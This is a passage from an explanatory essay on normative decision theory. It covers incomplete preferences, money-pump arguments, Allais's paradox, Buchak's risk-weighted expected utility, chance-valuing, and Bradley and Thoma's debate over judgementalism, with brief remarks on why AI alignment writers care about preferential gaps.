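No single utility function can represent all of a person's preferences if they have gaps, but a set of functions can. The woman's preferences might correspond to two functions, one that favours the army and one that favours the priesthood. The table adds a third career, army chaplain, as a compromise between the two.

| | Function favouring the army | Function favouring the priesthood |
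|---|---|---|
| Army | 10 | 0 |
| Army with £1,000 more | 11 | 1 |
| Priesthood | 0 | 10 |
| Army chaplaincy | 4 | 4 |

The encyclopedia's entry suggests thinking of the functions as members of a committee. The woman has a preference only where the committee agrees. Formally, if U is the set of functions, then for all lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M exactly when, for every u in U, Σ L(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)·u(x).

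Both functions rank the better-paid army career above the ordinary one, so she prefers it. They disagree about whether either army career is better than the priesthood, so she has a preferential gap between the priesthood and each army career, including the one that pays £1,000 more.

Aumann took the first step by showing that incomplete preferences have at least one utility function that never contradicts them, although it also ranks pairs that the agent leaves unranked. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that a set of utility functions can represent the preferences exactly, and that this set is unique in a precise sense. Their theorem requires the standard axioms other than completeness, and covers any finite set of prizes and many infinite ones. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* shows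 that the usual continuity condition does not guarantee such a set in some very large spaces of options.

Preferences can therefore be incomplete and still be subject to rational requirements. Each function in the set is one way of filling in the woman's gaps without violating an axiom. This suggests a weaker requirement, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) attributes to many decision theorists, that an agent's preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that they can be completed in a way that satisfies the axioms. The requirement permits the woman's gaps but forbids cycles, because no transitive ranking can contain one.

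A set of functions still leaves open what she may choose. Aumann allowed any option unless the agent prefers another to it. His rule allows her to become a chaplain, since one function ranks the chaplaincy above the priesthood and the other ranks it above the army. Isaac Levi's stricter rule allows only options that at least one function ranks highest. Neither function ranks the chaplaincy highest, so Levi's rule excludes it.

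### Trading away £1,000

Preferential gaps also seem to leave people open to exploitation. Suppose the woman holds an offer of the better-paid army career, A+. A recruiter offers to swap it for a place in a seminary, B. She does not prefer A+ to B, so she may accept. The recruiter then offers to swap the seminary place for the ordinary army career, A. She does not prefer B to A, so she may accept again. If she does, she has lost £1,000 a year for nothing. This can happen even if she knew about both offers from the start.

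If her preferences were complete and transitive, this could not happen. She would accept B in exchange for A+ only if she found B at least as good as A+. She would then prefer B to A and refuse the second exchange.

This pump is weaker than the pumps against cyclic preferences. The professor with the cycle had to pay, given his preferences and his foresight. The woman may pay, but she could also refuse either exchange without acting against any preference.

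Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, argued in 2023 that an agent with incomplete preferences can protect herself by never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. If she gives up A+ for B, she then refuses A, because she prefers A+ to A. She can still go from the army to the seminary, but she can't go back to the army on worse terms.

The policy would be unattractive if it sometimes made her act against her preferences. Thornley argues that it never does, assuming that her strict preferences are transitive and that she can foresee the offers and her own responses to them. Suppose the policy forced her to take Z although she preferred another available option, Y. It could exclude Y only because she had earlier turned down something better, X. Since she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she also prefers X to Z. Every other option that the policy excluded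 was also worse than something she had turned down. With foresight, she would not have given up something for the prospect of results that were all worse than options she had already had. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Petersen later developed the idea into a formal rule for choices over time that makes agents with incomplete preferences invulnerable to money pumps.

*Choices without preferences* offers a related explanation of why people often stick with what they have and demand more to give up a mug than they would have paid to get it. Economists usually treat this behaviour as an anomaly, but on this explanation a rational person with incomplete preferences might behave this way. For the woman holding A+, keeping it is one safe way to deal with the recruiter.

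### Does the past matter?

Thornley's policy lets the woman's past choices restrict her present ones, which Gustafsson's premise of decision-tree separability forbids. At the second offer, she chooses between B and A. Someone else with the same preferences who never had A+ would be free to take A when facing the same choice. By separability, the woman must be free to take it too.

Separability is easier to doubt here than in the case of the professor, who could keep to his plan only by refusing a post he preferred. The woman's present preferences leave the choice between B and A open, so she can let her earlier choice settle it without going against any of them.

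Gustafsson's reply to this milder resolve is reasonable if we consider only the moment when the agent abandons the policy. But the two exchanges together leave her with something she likes less than what she started with, and she can foresee this. A defender of preferential gaps can say that rationality forbids making both exchanges without forbidding either one, much as it forbids a cycle of preferences without forbidding any particular preference in it. On that view, she traded irrationally, but her preferences are rational.

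Gustafsson also has a version of the money pump that is meant to leave the agent no way to avoid exploitation. It relies on principles of precaution, which roughly say that an agent should avoid a later choice that could leave her worse off and couldn't leave her better off. These principles are less plausible when the later choice is entirely up to her. If she can decline the bad option when the time comes, she seems to have no reason to pay to avoid being offered it.

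The policy runs into more trouble when chance determines the options. Suppose the recruiter tosses a coin and offers the woman a choice between A+ and B if it lands heads, or between A and B if it lands tails. She might take B after heads and A after tails. Neither choice goes against a preference, and after tails she has never turned down A+, because the recruiter didn't offer it. But this plan gives her even chances of A and B, whereas taking A+ after heads and B after tails would have given her even chances of A+ and B. The alternative scores 5.5 on both utility functions in the table, while her plan scores 5 on both.

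An agent with a single utility function would never end up with the worse plan, because that would require the function to rank B at least as high as A+ and A at least as high as B. An agent with incomplete preferences can also avoid the worse plan, without completing her preferences in advance. Before the toss, she can pick a whole plan to which she prefers no other available plan, and then keep to it. If her preferences satisfy independence, this will never require her to act against them. If she preferred a different option after tails, for example, swapping it into the plan would have given her a plan that she preferred from the start. She can therefore keep the gap in her preferences, but she has to look further ahead than Thornley's simple policy requires, and she still has to reject separability.

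Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* considers a choice between careers in law and as a clarinettist, where it seems reasonable not to judge either career at least as preferred as the other. This can be interpreted as showing either that rational preferences may be incomplete or that they may be indeterminate. Gustafsson argues that the difference is crucial to the money-pump argument for transitivity. It might matter because an agent who violates transitivity only by having neither a preference nor indifference between x and z has no cycle that anyone could exploit. If the preference between x and z is merely indeterminate, every way of settling it yields a preference or indifference, and the argument can be applied to each.

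This offers defenders of completeness a different way to understand the recruiter's trades, though it does not answer Thornley, whose target is the money-pump argument for completeness. If the woman's preferences are complete but indeterminate, then on any way of settling them, at least one of her two exchanges goes against a preference. It is indeterminate which exchange was the mistake, but she definitely made one. The indeterminacy view can therefore explain what went wrong without appealing to her past. But it gives no reason to think that every way of settling her preferences must produce a complete ranking, which people who believe in gaps deny.

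Writers on AI are interested in this because some of them argue that a sufficiently advanced system would satisfy the axioms, since otherwise others could exploit it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* sides with Thornley and Petersen, and treats their replies as a strong case against separability and so against the view that rationality requires the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, focus more on gaps in people's preferences. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that the answers are incomparable. A person forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person will look less than fully rational to the system. In their model,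 a system always defers to a fully rational human, but defers to a less rational one only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what the human wants. They conclude that designers should stop assuming that human preferences are complete.

### A conflict with independence

The views so far drop completeness and keep the other axioms. Lederman shows that this combination has a drawback. Take, for example, a shopper who always prefers more of either apples or oranges. In the trade (4, −2), the shopper gains four apples and loses two oranges. In the trade (−2, 4), the shopper loses two apples and gains four oranges. The shopper has a preferential gap between each trade and no change. Someone then offers to toss a coin and make one trade if it lands heads and the other if it lands tails.

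On average, the shopper would gain one apple and one orange, which they would prefer to no change, so it seems they should prefer the coin toss. But they will get only one of the two trades, and they don't prefer either to what they have now. Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance captures this second consideration: if an agent prefers one lottery to another, they must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

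The obvious suspect is the averaging. An even chance of (4, 4) and (−2, −2) has the same average as the shopper's coin toss, and it would be quite reasonable to prefer that lottery to no change without preferring the coin toss. Averages leave out which gains come with which losses. Lederman therefore assumes only that the shopper goes by averages when a gamble involves one kind of fruit and the amount of the other is fixed. With independence, this is already enough to produce the conflict:

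1. The shopper finds an even chance of gaining or losing four apples as good as no change, and likewise for oranges.
2. By independence, the shopper finds an even mixture of those two gambles as good as no change. It has four equally likely outcomes: (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
3. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4) and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Each replacement only adds fruit, so by independence the shopper prefers the new lottery to no change.
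4. Two of the new outcomes, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in oranges, so the shopper finds an even chance of them as good as (4, −2). The other two, (0, 4) and (−4, 4), differ only in apples, and an even chance of them is as good as (−2, 4).
5. By independence again, the shopper finds the new lottery as good as an even chance of (4, −2) and (−2, 4). So they prefer that coin toss to no change, which violates Negative Dominance.

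The proof requires only the two gaps, so the shopper may still be able to compare apples and oranges in other cases. They might happily give up one orange for a hundred apples, for example. Lederman also shows that the conflict remains if the shopper cares less about each additional apple, or values gambles in a single fruit at something other than their average. A large enough set of utility functions can satisfy both principles, but the functions then differ even on the value of a coin flip between gaining and losing four apples. Lederman thinks this state of mind is permissible, but that a rational person could surely have firmer views about apples.

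Negative Dominance is weaker than a principle Caspar Hare discussed in 2010, on which you should not prefer one option to another if, however things turn out, you would not prefer what it gives you to what the other gives you. Suppose a coin decides which of two envelopes contains the woman's army contract and which contains her place in the seminary, and someone adds £1,000 to the left envelope. However the coin lands, she doesn't prefer what is in the left envelope to what is in the right one. Hare's principle therefore implies that she should not prefer the left envelope, although it gives her the same chances of the same careers plus £1,000. Negative Dominance doesn't imply this, because taking the left envelope could give her the army career with £1,000, which she prefers to the army career alone, a possible outcome of taking the right one.

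Someone who accepts gaps in preference has to decide which principle to give up. Keeping independence means keeping the representation by a set of utility functions, which leads to some odd preferences. On the table above, an even chance of the army and the priesthood scores 5 on both functions, while the chaplaincy scores 4. So the woman prefers tossing a coin between the army and the priesthood to becoming a chaplain, although she prefers neither career to the chaplaincy. Once the coin has landed, she no longer prefers the career she got to the chaplaincy. She might pay to toss the coin and then, whichever way it landed, exchange the result for the chaplaincy. A plan made in advance would stop her, but she would be relying on it because her preference for the toss disappears as soon as she learns the result.

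Keeping Negative Dominance requires giving up independence, at least when a lottery includes outcomes that the agent cannot compare with each other. Lederman constructs a consistent theory that does this. The shopper still goes by averages when they can compare all the outcomes of a lottery, and still prefers a lottery that improves the chances of getting something better. But the shopper can be indifferent between no change and each of two gambles, yet not indifferent between no change and a coin toss between those gambles. People who reject independence for other reasons usually appeal to caution about the worst outcomes, and Lederman does not see how that could explain these cases. He also has not found a simple formula for the resulting preferences. Without independence, the agent also loses the assurance that keeping to a good plan will never mean acting against a preference. Lederman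 acknowledges that some readers will take the conflict as another argument for completeness. They would then have to tell the woman that, if an extra £1,000 does not make her prefer the army, she must already prefer the priesthood or be indifferent between it and the better-paid army career.

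## The view that attitudes to risk may break independence

Lederman's shopper has trouble with independence because some trades are hard to compare. But most people who reject the axiom can rank all the prizes, and object only to judging a gamble by its average. Maurice Allais gave their best-known example in 1953.

### Allais's two choices

Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Four gambles pay out according to the number that comes up.

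| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| B | nothing | £5m | £1m |
| C | £1m | £1m | nothing |
| D | nothing | £5m | nothing |

A is £1m for certain. B is an 89 per cent chance of £1m, a 10 per cent chance of £5m and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. C is an 11 per cent chance of £1m, and D is a 10 per cent chance of £5m.

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. With A they are sure of a million, and they would rather not risk it. With C or D they will probably get nothing, so they choose D for its bigger prize.

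No utility function fits both preferences. Preferring A to B requires

u(£1m) > 0.89·u(£1m) + 0.10·u(£5m) + 0.01·u(£0),

and subtracting 0.89·u(£1m) from each side leaves

0.11·u(£1m) > 0.10·u(£5m) + 0.01·u(£0).

Preferring D to C requires

0.10·u(£5m) + 0.90·u(£0) > 0.11·u(£1m) + 0.89·u(£0),

and subtracting 0.89·u(£0) from each side leaves

0.10·u(£5m) + 0.01·u(£0) > 0.11·u(£1m).

The two results contradict each other, however much or little the person values the extra £4m.

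In the table, A and C differ only in the last column, as do B and D. On the first eleven tickets, both choices are between £1m for certain and a 10/11 chance of £5m. On the other 89 tickets, A pays the same as B, and C the same as D. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D as well.

Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley, in *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016), explain the pattern in terms of the risk of getting nothing. Choosing A over B cuts that risk from 1 per cent to zero, while choosing C over D cuts it from 90 per cent to 89. Both choices give up a 10 per cent chance of £5m instead of £1m. Under expected utility theory the two cuts must have equal value, but many people would give up more to remove a risk entirely than to make a large risk slightly smaller.

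### Two reasons for caution

Expected utility theory allows some caution about money. Someone who gets less from each extra pound will prefer £50 to an even chance of £100 or nothing. But this account seems to treat two attitudes as one. The philosopher Bengt Hansson described a professional gambler who refuses to swap his one copy of a favourite book for an even chance of three copies or none. He has nothing against risk, but a second and third copy would be almost worthless to him. Someone else who valued every copy equally might make the same choice because they dislike gambling, yet the theory gives both of them the same utility function.

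A defender of the theory can answer that utilities only represent preferences and are not meant to explain them. That reply works for the book, but not for Allais's choices, which no utilities represent. It also leaves a problem that Matthew Rabin pointed out in 2000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proved that an expected utility maximiser who would refuse, at any level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. Plenty of people would refuse the small bet, but hardly any of them would refuse the large one if the prize were big enough.

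One old argument for giving the average so much weight is that choosing the option with the best average does best in the long run. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a bet that costs 40p and pays £1 if a coin lands heads. Someone who takes it many times will almost certainly make about 10p a time. Similar results hold for a varied series of decisions, provided that they are independent and the stakes are not too extreme. A once-in-a-lifetime choice between £1m and a chance of £5m fits those conditions poorly, so the long-run argument gives little reason to prefer B to A.

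### Risk-weighted expected utility

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2015), Lara Buchak holds that expected utility theory leaves out one of the attitudes that determine an agent's preferences. She thinks preferences depend not only on utilities and degrees of belief but also on how much weight the agent gives to worse possibilities relative to better ones. Two people could therefore agree about the value and probability of every prize and still disagree about whether a gamble is worth the risk. Buchak holds that each may decide this for themselves without being irrational.

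To calculate the risk-weighted expected utility of a gamble, list its outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Then

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)·[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which is guaranteed, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that improvement. The risk function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

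Buchak's example of a cautious agent is Rhoda, whose risk function is r(p) = p². Suppose that nothing, £1m and £5m have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for her. Then:

- A = 1
- B = 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901
- C = 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D = 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

So Rhoda prefers A to B and D to C. Eulalie has the same utilities but maximises expected utility. She values A, B, C and D at 1, 1.09, 0.11 and 0.20, so she prefers B to A and D to C.

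In both choices, the 10 per cent chance of £5m instead of £1m adds 0.01 to an option's value for Rhoda. In the first choice, taking that option lowers her chance of at least £1m from 100 per cent to 99, which subtracts 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199. This is more than 0.01, so she prefers the certain £1m. In the second, it lowers her chance of at least £1m from 11 per cent to 10, which subtracts only 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021, so she prefers the chance of £5m.

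The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the risk function can be thought of as a view about fairness among the people the agent might turn out to be. Rhoda has a hundred possible future selves, one for each ticket. Exchanging A for B takes £1m from one of them and gives ten others £4m more each. Eulalie judges the exchange by its total benefit, while Rhoda gives more weight to the self who ends up with nothing.

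The theory still restricts preferences. Rhoda's are complete and transitive, and she never prefers a gamble that pays less on every ticket. She even obeys the sure-thing principle when she compares gambles that rank the tickets in the same order. Allais's gambles rank them differently, since ticket 1 is the only losing ticket in B but wins in C, where tickets 12 to 100 lose.

The theory also avoids Rabin's result. If Rhoda valued every dollar equally, she would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, but she would accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount over $3,000.

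### Paying for the same gamble twice

The main objection to preferences like Rhoda's concerns choices over time. To her, a 10/11 chance of £5m is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, while £1m for certain is worth 1. So she would prefer that gamble to the £1m, although she prefers A to B.

Suppose she holds B, and a dealer offers to swap it for A if she pays £1. She pays. The organiser then announces whether the winning number is 11 or lower, without revealing the number. If it is higher, she gets £1m, as she would have with B, less the £1 she paid. If it is 11 or lower, the dealer offers her a 10/11 chance of £5m in place of her £1m, for another £1. She pays again. She now has what B would have given her at this point, less £2.

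This happens only if Rhoda doesn't look ahead. If she is a "sophisticated chooser", who uses backward induction, she sees that she would pay for the gamble if the number were 11 or lower, so buying A would mean getting B at a higher price. She keeps B and pays nothing.

Gustafsson has a pump for her too. This time Rhoda starts with A, and the dealer tells her about both offers in advance:

1. Pay £1 now to keep A, with no more offers.
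2. If she refuses, and the number turns out to be 11 or lower, exchange the £1m for a 10/11 chance of £5m, for free.

Rhoda knows that she would accept the exchange, so refusing to pay would in effect leave her with B. She prefers A less £1 to B, so she pays. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing both offers.

Some people with Allais's preferences would rather have £1m for certain than a 10/11 chance of £5m. The dealer can exploit them in the same way by starting them off with D. Gustafsson also has a pump that works whichever of these they prefer. A coin toss will give Rhoda C if it lands heads and B if it lands tails. After the toss, the dealer will charge £2 to replace C with D, or B with A. Before the toss, the dealer offers to go away for £1.

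Rhoda would accept either exchange, so if she doesn't pay the dealer to go away, she faces a coin toss between D and A, less £2. With or without the exchanges, her overall chances are 5 per cent for £5m, 50 per cent for £1m and 45 per cent for nothing, so she pays the dealer £1 to go away. Gustafsson needs only one principle to recommend this, that the same chances are better with a smaller fee, and a cautious person can accept it as readily as anyone else.

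Gustafsson uses completeness and transitivity to establish independence in full, but neither of these pumps against Rhoda depends on those assumptions. Both pumps do depend on decision-tree separability, so a resolute chooser can escape them. Before the draw, Rhoda plans to keep her £1m if the number is 11 or lower. If it is, she sticks to the plan, although she would rather gamble if she were choosing afresh.

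Rhoda can explain this better than the professor with cyclic preferences could. On Buchak's theory, the value of one part of a gamble depends on the rest of it. The £1m on tickets 1 to 11 was worth more to her as part of a guarantee than on its own, and she can have a guarantee only if she doesn't gamble that part away. Gustafsson would answer that the guarantee no longer matters once tickets 12 to 100 have been ruled out.

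### Turning down free information

*Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (Briggs 2015) makes this argument against sophisticated choosers. Before Rhoda chooses between A and B, someone offers to tell her whether the winning number is 11 or lower. If she listens, she also gets a bonus on top of whatever she wins, worth 0.005 to her on every ticket.

If she listens and the number is 11 or lower, she will choose B, because it now gives her a 10/11 chance of £5m. If the number is higher, A and B pay the same. Listening is therefore the same as choosing B with the bonus, which is worth 0.9951. Choosing A without listening is worth 1, so she turns down both the information and the bonus. Yet listening and then choosing A whatever she heard would have been worth 1.005 and left her better off on every ticket.

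Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose something when another available option is better on every ticket. But on one view, the better option wasn't available to Rhoda, because a person is a series of selves, each deciding only what to do now. Rhoda's present self can decide to listen, but she can't make her later self choose A, so neither self can choose the whole plan. This view implies that neither self is irrational, as in Hedden's comparison with the prisoner's dilemma.

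On the alternative view, the agent is the whole person, who can choose a plan and carry it out. The better plan is then available, but Rhoda should be resolute. If she is, she will get A with the bonus. Buchak does not choose between these views, though she thinks the alternative may be better if a person's selves have a unity that separate people lack. She argues that no one has good reason to combine sophisticated choice with the claim that the better plan was available. She accepts that this is a drawback, because defenders of her theory cannot hold both that people should choose in the sophisticated way and that rationality applies to a person over time.

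There may be a further problem, because both defences would also work for the professor with cyclic preferences. He too can be resolute or blame the loss on a conflict between his selves. Buchak's theory requires transitivity, so anyone who uses these defences for Rhoda will need something other than a money pump to explain what is wrong with cyclic preferences.

### Estimates and hidden expected utility

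Richard Pettigrew objects that Rhoda's valuations are bad estimates. In Buchak's illustration, a bet on heads is worth 100 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, and a bet on tails is the reverse. Eulalie values each bet at 50 and Rhoda values each at 25. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other 0. If we square the errors and add them up, Eulalie's total is 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000, while Rhoda's is 5,625 + 625 = 6,250. Rhoda's estimates are therefore further from the truth in either case, and Pettigrew proves that anyone who does not maximise expected utility faces a similar problem.

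Buchak replies that this doesn't make Rhoda choose badly. If she can have 50 units for certain instead, she will take them, and neither bet is better than that on both heads and tails. She wants to rank her options, not predict what a bet will pay, and for that purpose she cares more about overvaluing a bet that turns out badly than about undervaluing one that turns out well. Adding up squared errors treats the two mistakes alike, and whether to do that is what she and Eulalie disagree about. Still, Buchak concedes that her theory gives up the attractive idea that the value of an option is the agent's best estimate of how good it will turn out to be.

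Pettigrew also argues that Rhoda maximises expected utility if we describe each outcome as including the gamble that produced it. We find the new utilities by dividing each outcome's contribution to the gamble's risk-weighted value by the outcome's probability. For B, they are 0 for nothing, 1.09 for £1m and 0.2 for £5m. Their expected value is 0.89 × 1.09 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.9901, the same as B's risk-weighted value.

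Buchak had doubted that anyone could find a consistent way of doing this, and gives Pettigrew credit for it. But the new utilities are strange, because winning £5m from B gets a lower utility than winning £1m from B. This order also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If Rhoda's original utilities had been −1, 0 and 1, all her preferences among gambles would have been the same, but the new utilities would be −1.99, 0 and 0.1, and £5m would rank above £1m. So if Rhoda has a view about which of these outcomes is better, we can't learn it from the new utilities. Buchak thinks this problem arises because Pettigrew tries to represent two attitudes with one number.

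### Prizes that are gambles themselves

Briggs's more practical worry is that Rhoda will find it hard to break a decision into manageable parts. For example, a customer may not know whether a frozen yoghurt is cursed or whether it comes with a free topping. Eulalie can average the cursed cases and the other cases separately, then combine the results. This is harder for Rhoda because the value she gives one part of a gamble can depend on what might happen in the others.

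Buchak shows that Rhoda can still simplify her decision in some ways. Every cursed yoghurt is worse than every uncursed one, so she can assess the two groups separately as long as the chance of a curse stays the same. She can't do this for yoghurts with and without toppings, because some in each group are better than some in the other. Buchak suggests that this limit matters little, since a sensible customer would think about the curse first.

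It matters more when we ask what counts as a prize. A million pounds might be followed by a long and happy life or a short and miserable one, so it is itself a gamble. Eulalie can sum up everything that might follow in a single number, but Rhoda often can't, because some lives that begin with nothing go better than some that begin with £1m. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, argue that Buchak's theory therefore has to apply to whole lives. On one natural way of rewriting Allais's gambles in those terms, the model in her book gives risk-seeking preferences instead of risk-averse ones. Buchak offered two replies, and Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, find technical and philosophical problems with both. This weakens the claim that risk-weighted utility explains why people prefer A to B and D to C, though it doesn't show that those preferences are irrational.

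### Caring about the chances themselves

Stefánsson and Bradley agree with Buchak that Allais's preferences can be rational, but they don't think that attitudes to risk are separate from desires. On their view, people can want or dislike chances for their own sake.

Suppose you drive home safely, then discover that one of your wheels was so loose that only luck kept it on. Decision theorists usually hold that the risk wasn't bad for you, because chances matter only for what they might bring about. Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, call this principle Chance Neutrality, which says that once you know whether something happened, you should be indifferent to how likely it was.

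Proponents of this view offer two counterexamples to independence. Ann climbs mountains partly to face danger. She doesn't want to die, and she avoids climbs that are too risky, but a climb with no risk would mean little to her. Bob's father has a spare watch and plans to give it to Bob's sibling. Bob doesn't want the watch, but he is outraged until his father agrees to toss a coin for it. If Bob loses the toss, he still won't have the watch, but he will have had a chance at it.

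A defender of Chance Neutrality could say that Ann really wants excitement and Bob really wants fair treatment. Stefánsson and Bradley think this is wrong about Ann. She would value a simulated climb less even if it were just as exciting, and she is proud of herself because the danger was real. They also think that, for Bob, having a chance at the watch is part of being treated fairly by his father.

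They then prove that Chance Neutrality and David Lewis's Principal Principle together imply expected utility: the value of a lottery is the average value of its prizes, weighted by their chances. According to the Principal Principle, people who know the objective chance of an event should believe in it to that degree. Stefánsson and Bradley accept this principle but think that Allais's preferences are rational, so they reject Chance Neutrality. But someone who is sure that past chances shouldn't matter can use the same proof to argue that Allais's preferences are irrational. The argument therefore needs the example of Ann and Bob, which is a reason to doubt Chance Neutrality that has nothing to do with Allais.

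On this view, winning nothing after a 99 per cent chance of becoming a millionaire can be worse than winning nothing after a 10 per cent chance. Other philosophers get a similar result by adding regret to the description of the outcome. For Stefánsson and Bradley, the chance itself can make the outcome worse, whether or not the loser feels regret. An agent who values chances in this way still maximises expected value.

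Buchak would say that winning nothing is equally bad for Rhoda in both cases, and that only the weight she gives that possibility beforehand differs. People who prefer A to B could ask themselves whether they would mind losing with B more than losing with D. Some probably would. But Stefánsson and Bradley would find it hard to explain the preferences of someone who answered no and still preferred A to B and D to C, which Buchak could easily explain.

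Bets on unfamiliar coins support Stefánsson and Bradley's view over risk-weighted utility. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. Many people would rather bet on the fair coin, even if they are equally confident that each will land heads. Risk-weighted utility cannot explain this preference, because the prizes and degrees of belief are the same for both bets. But the fair coin gives a 50 per cent chance of winning, while the other gives either no chance or a certainty. Someone who cares about chances can prefer the fair coin, as long as they value a 50 per cent chance of winning at more than the midpoint between the values of no chance and a certainty.

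## The view that preferences should track desires and reasons

The arguments so far have mostly concerned whether an agent's preferences are consistent with each other, but consistent preferences can still have little to do with what the agent wants. Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, describe Jones, who has a glass of old single malt whisky in front of him. Given everything he believes and wants, drinking it is the best thing he could do, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. He can still satisfy every axiom, as long as his other preferences are those of a consistent puritan.

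On the view that preferences should track desires, something is wrong with Jones's preference whatever his other preferences are. A preference should first fit the agent's own desires and reasons, and only then the agent's other preferences.

### Preferences as overall judgements

The main rival to this view comes from Richard Bradley's 2017 book *Decision Theory with a Human Face*. Thoma (2019), in *Judgementalism about normative decision theory*, calls the position judgementalism and finds three claims in it:

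- A preference is a judgement that one option is more desirable than another, all things considered.
- These judgements are more basic than numerical utilities, which theorists derive from them.
- Only an agent's preferences directly constrain what the agent may rationally choose.

On this account, a woman buying a boat is trying to work out which boat really is better, not looking inward to discover what she wants. She can get this wrong without being irrational, provided that her judgements are consistent and she chooses in line with them. Comparisons come before numbers because people find comparisons easier. She can often say that one boat is better than another without being able to say by how much.

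All this rests on internalism, the view that what rationality requires of people depends only on their state of mind. Bradley defends it by arguing that "ought" implies "can", and that when people choose, they can only go by the judgements they have. Thoma thinks this defence would excuse too much. Someone who sincerely believed that intransitive preferences were fine would have no way of knowing better, and so would be doing nothing wrong. Thoma instead proposes that requirements of rationality must be able to guide people, so that anyone who knows the requirements should be able to meet them by reasoning from attitudes they already have.

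Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, replies that the person with intransitive preferences is irrational and ought to change them. But he thinks this "ought" is not itself a requirement of rationality and may come from the practical advantages of being rational. If he is right, showing that rationality requires transitivity does not yet show why someone who rejects transitivity should care.

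Thoma accepts internalism for the sake of argument and tries to show that it doesn't support judgementalism. People reason from many attitudes besides their overall rankings, so those attitudes might constrain their choices too.

### What an overall judgement rests on

Before the buyer can compare two boats, she has to decide which facts about them to consider. Suppose a man decides whether to take an umbrella without considering the rain, although he has a view about the weather and thinks it matters. He chooses irrationally, unless he happens to do what he would have done if he had considered it. Yet his judgements may be consistent, and he may act on them. According to Thoma, he goes wrong by ignoring his own judgement that rain is relevant. That judgement is not a preference between options, because he needs it to describe the options.

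A judgementalist might count a feature as relevant if including it would change the agent's ranking. To find this out, the buyer would have to rank the boats under the fuller description, and she decides what is relevant partly to save herself that work. The judgementalist could appeal instead to the ranking she would make if she did the work, but she can't reason from a ranking she hasn't made.

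Thoma next argues that an overall judgement must rest on judgements that are not overall. The buyer likes mahogany, and this counts in favour of any mahogany boat. In Bradley's theory, the objects of preference are propositions, such as "I own a mahogany boat". This proposition covers every way in which it might be true. If the buyer can afford a mahogany boat only by bankrupting herself or by accepting one that leaks, she may think it would be bad to own one. Or she may have no view about owning one, because she vaguely remembers environmental objections to mahogany. In either case, she can still like the property of being mahogany, considered apart from everything that might come with it, and count it in a boat's favour.

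Bradley answers that these attitudes can have propositions as their objects. If he wants a pear because he likes sweet pears, his attitude is to the proposition that pears are sweet. If the pear is also discoloured, and he dislikes discoloured fruit, he should consider the proposition that combines the two features. This gives him a proposition to evaluate in each case, but it doesn't fully answer Thoma. If the sweetest pears were usually rotten, learning that the pears were sweet could be bad news, even for someone who loved sweetness. And an attitude to the combination of sweetness and discolouration already results from weighing one against the other, which the separate attitudes were supposed to explain.

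### When the overall judgement is wrong

Suppose one boat has every property a buyer wants and another has only properties she dislikes, yet she judges the second boat better overall. This judgment is consistent with her other preferences. Should she buy the second boat?

Thoma thinks that an overall judgement is an attempt to add up the reasons the buyer already has, and does not give her a further reason. Similarly, if she added up a bill wrongly, she would not owe the wrong total. So she should choose the good boat, whether she corrects her judgement first, acts against it, or has made no overall judgement.

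A judgementalist could say that decision theory applies only to people whose overall judgements are correct, but then it has no advice for her in either case. Another possibility is that, in a narrow sense, she ought to act on her judgement, even though rationality as a whole requires the opposite. Thoma finds it hard to see what this narrow sense could be.

Bradley agrees with much of this. He says he never claimed that only preferences constrain choice, and he thinks that claim is false. He also accepts that attitudes to properties constrain preferences. But he keeps what he calls the Choice Principle, that people should choose the option they most prefer. In his view, if the buyer prefers the bad boat, she has already broken a requirement of rationality by forming a preference that does not reflect her attitudes.

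Thoma and Bradley still disagree somewhat. If the buyer goes on preferring the bad boat but takes the good one, she violates the Choice Principle. Thoma would say that her choice is rational, although her earlier reasoning was not. Bradley's reply also works less well for the buyer who has made no overall judgement. She has no preference, so the Choice Principle can't guide her. Requiring her preferences to reflect her attitudes will help only if she must also form a preference, and Bradley allows preferences to be incomplete.

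### Preferences as what the reasons support

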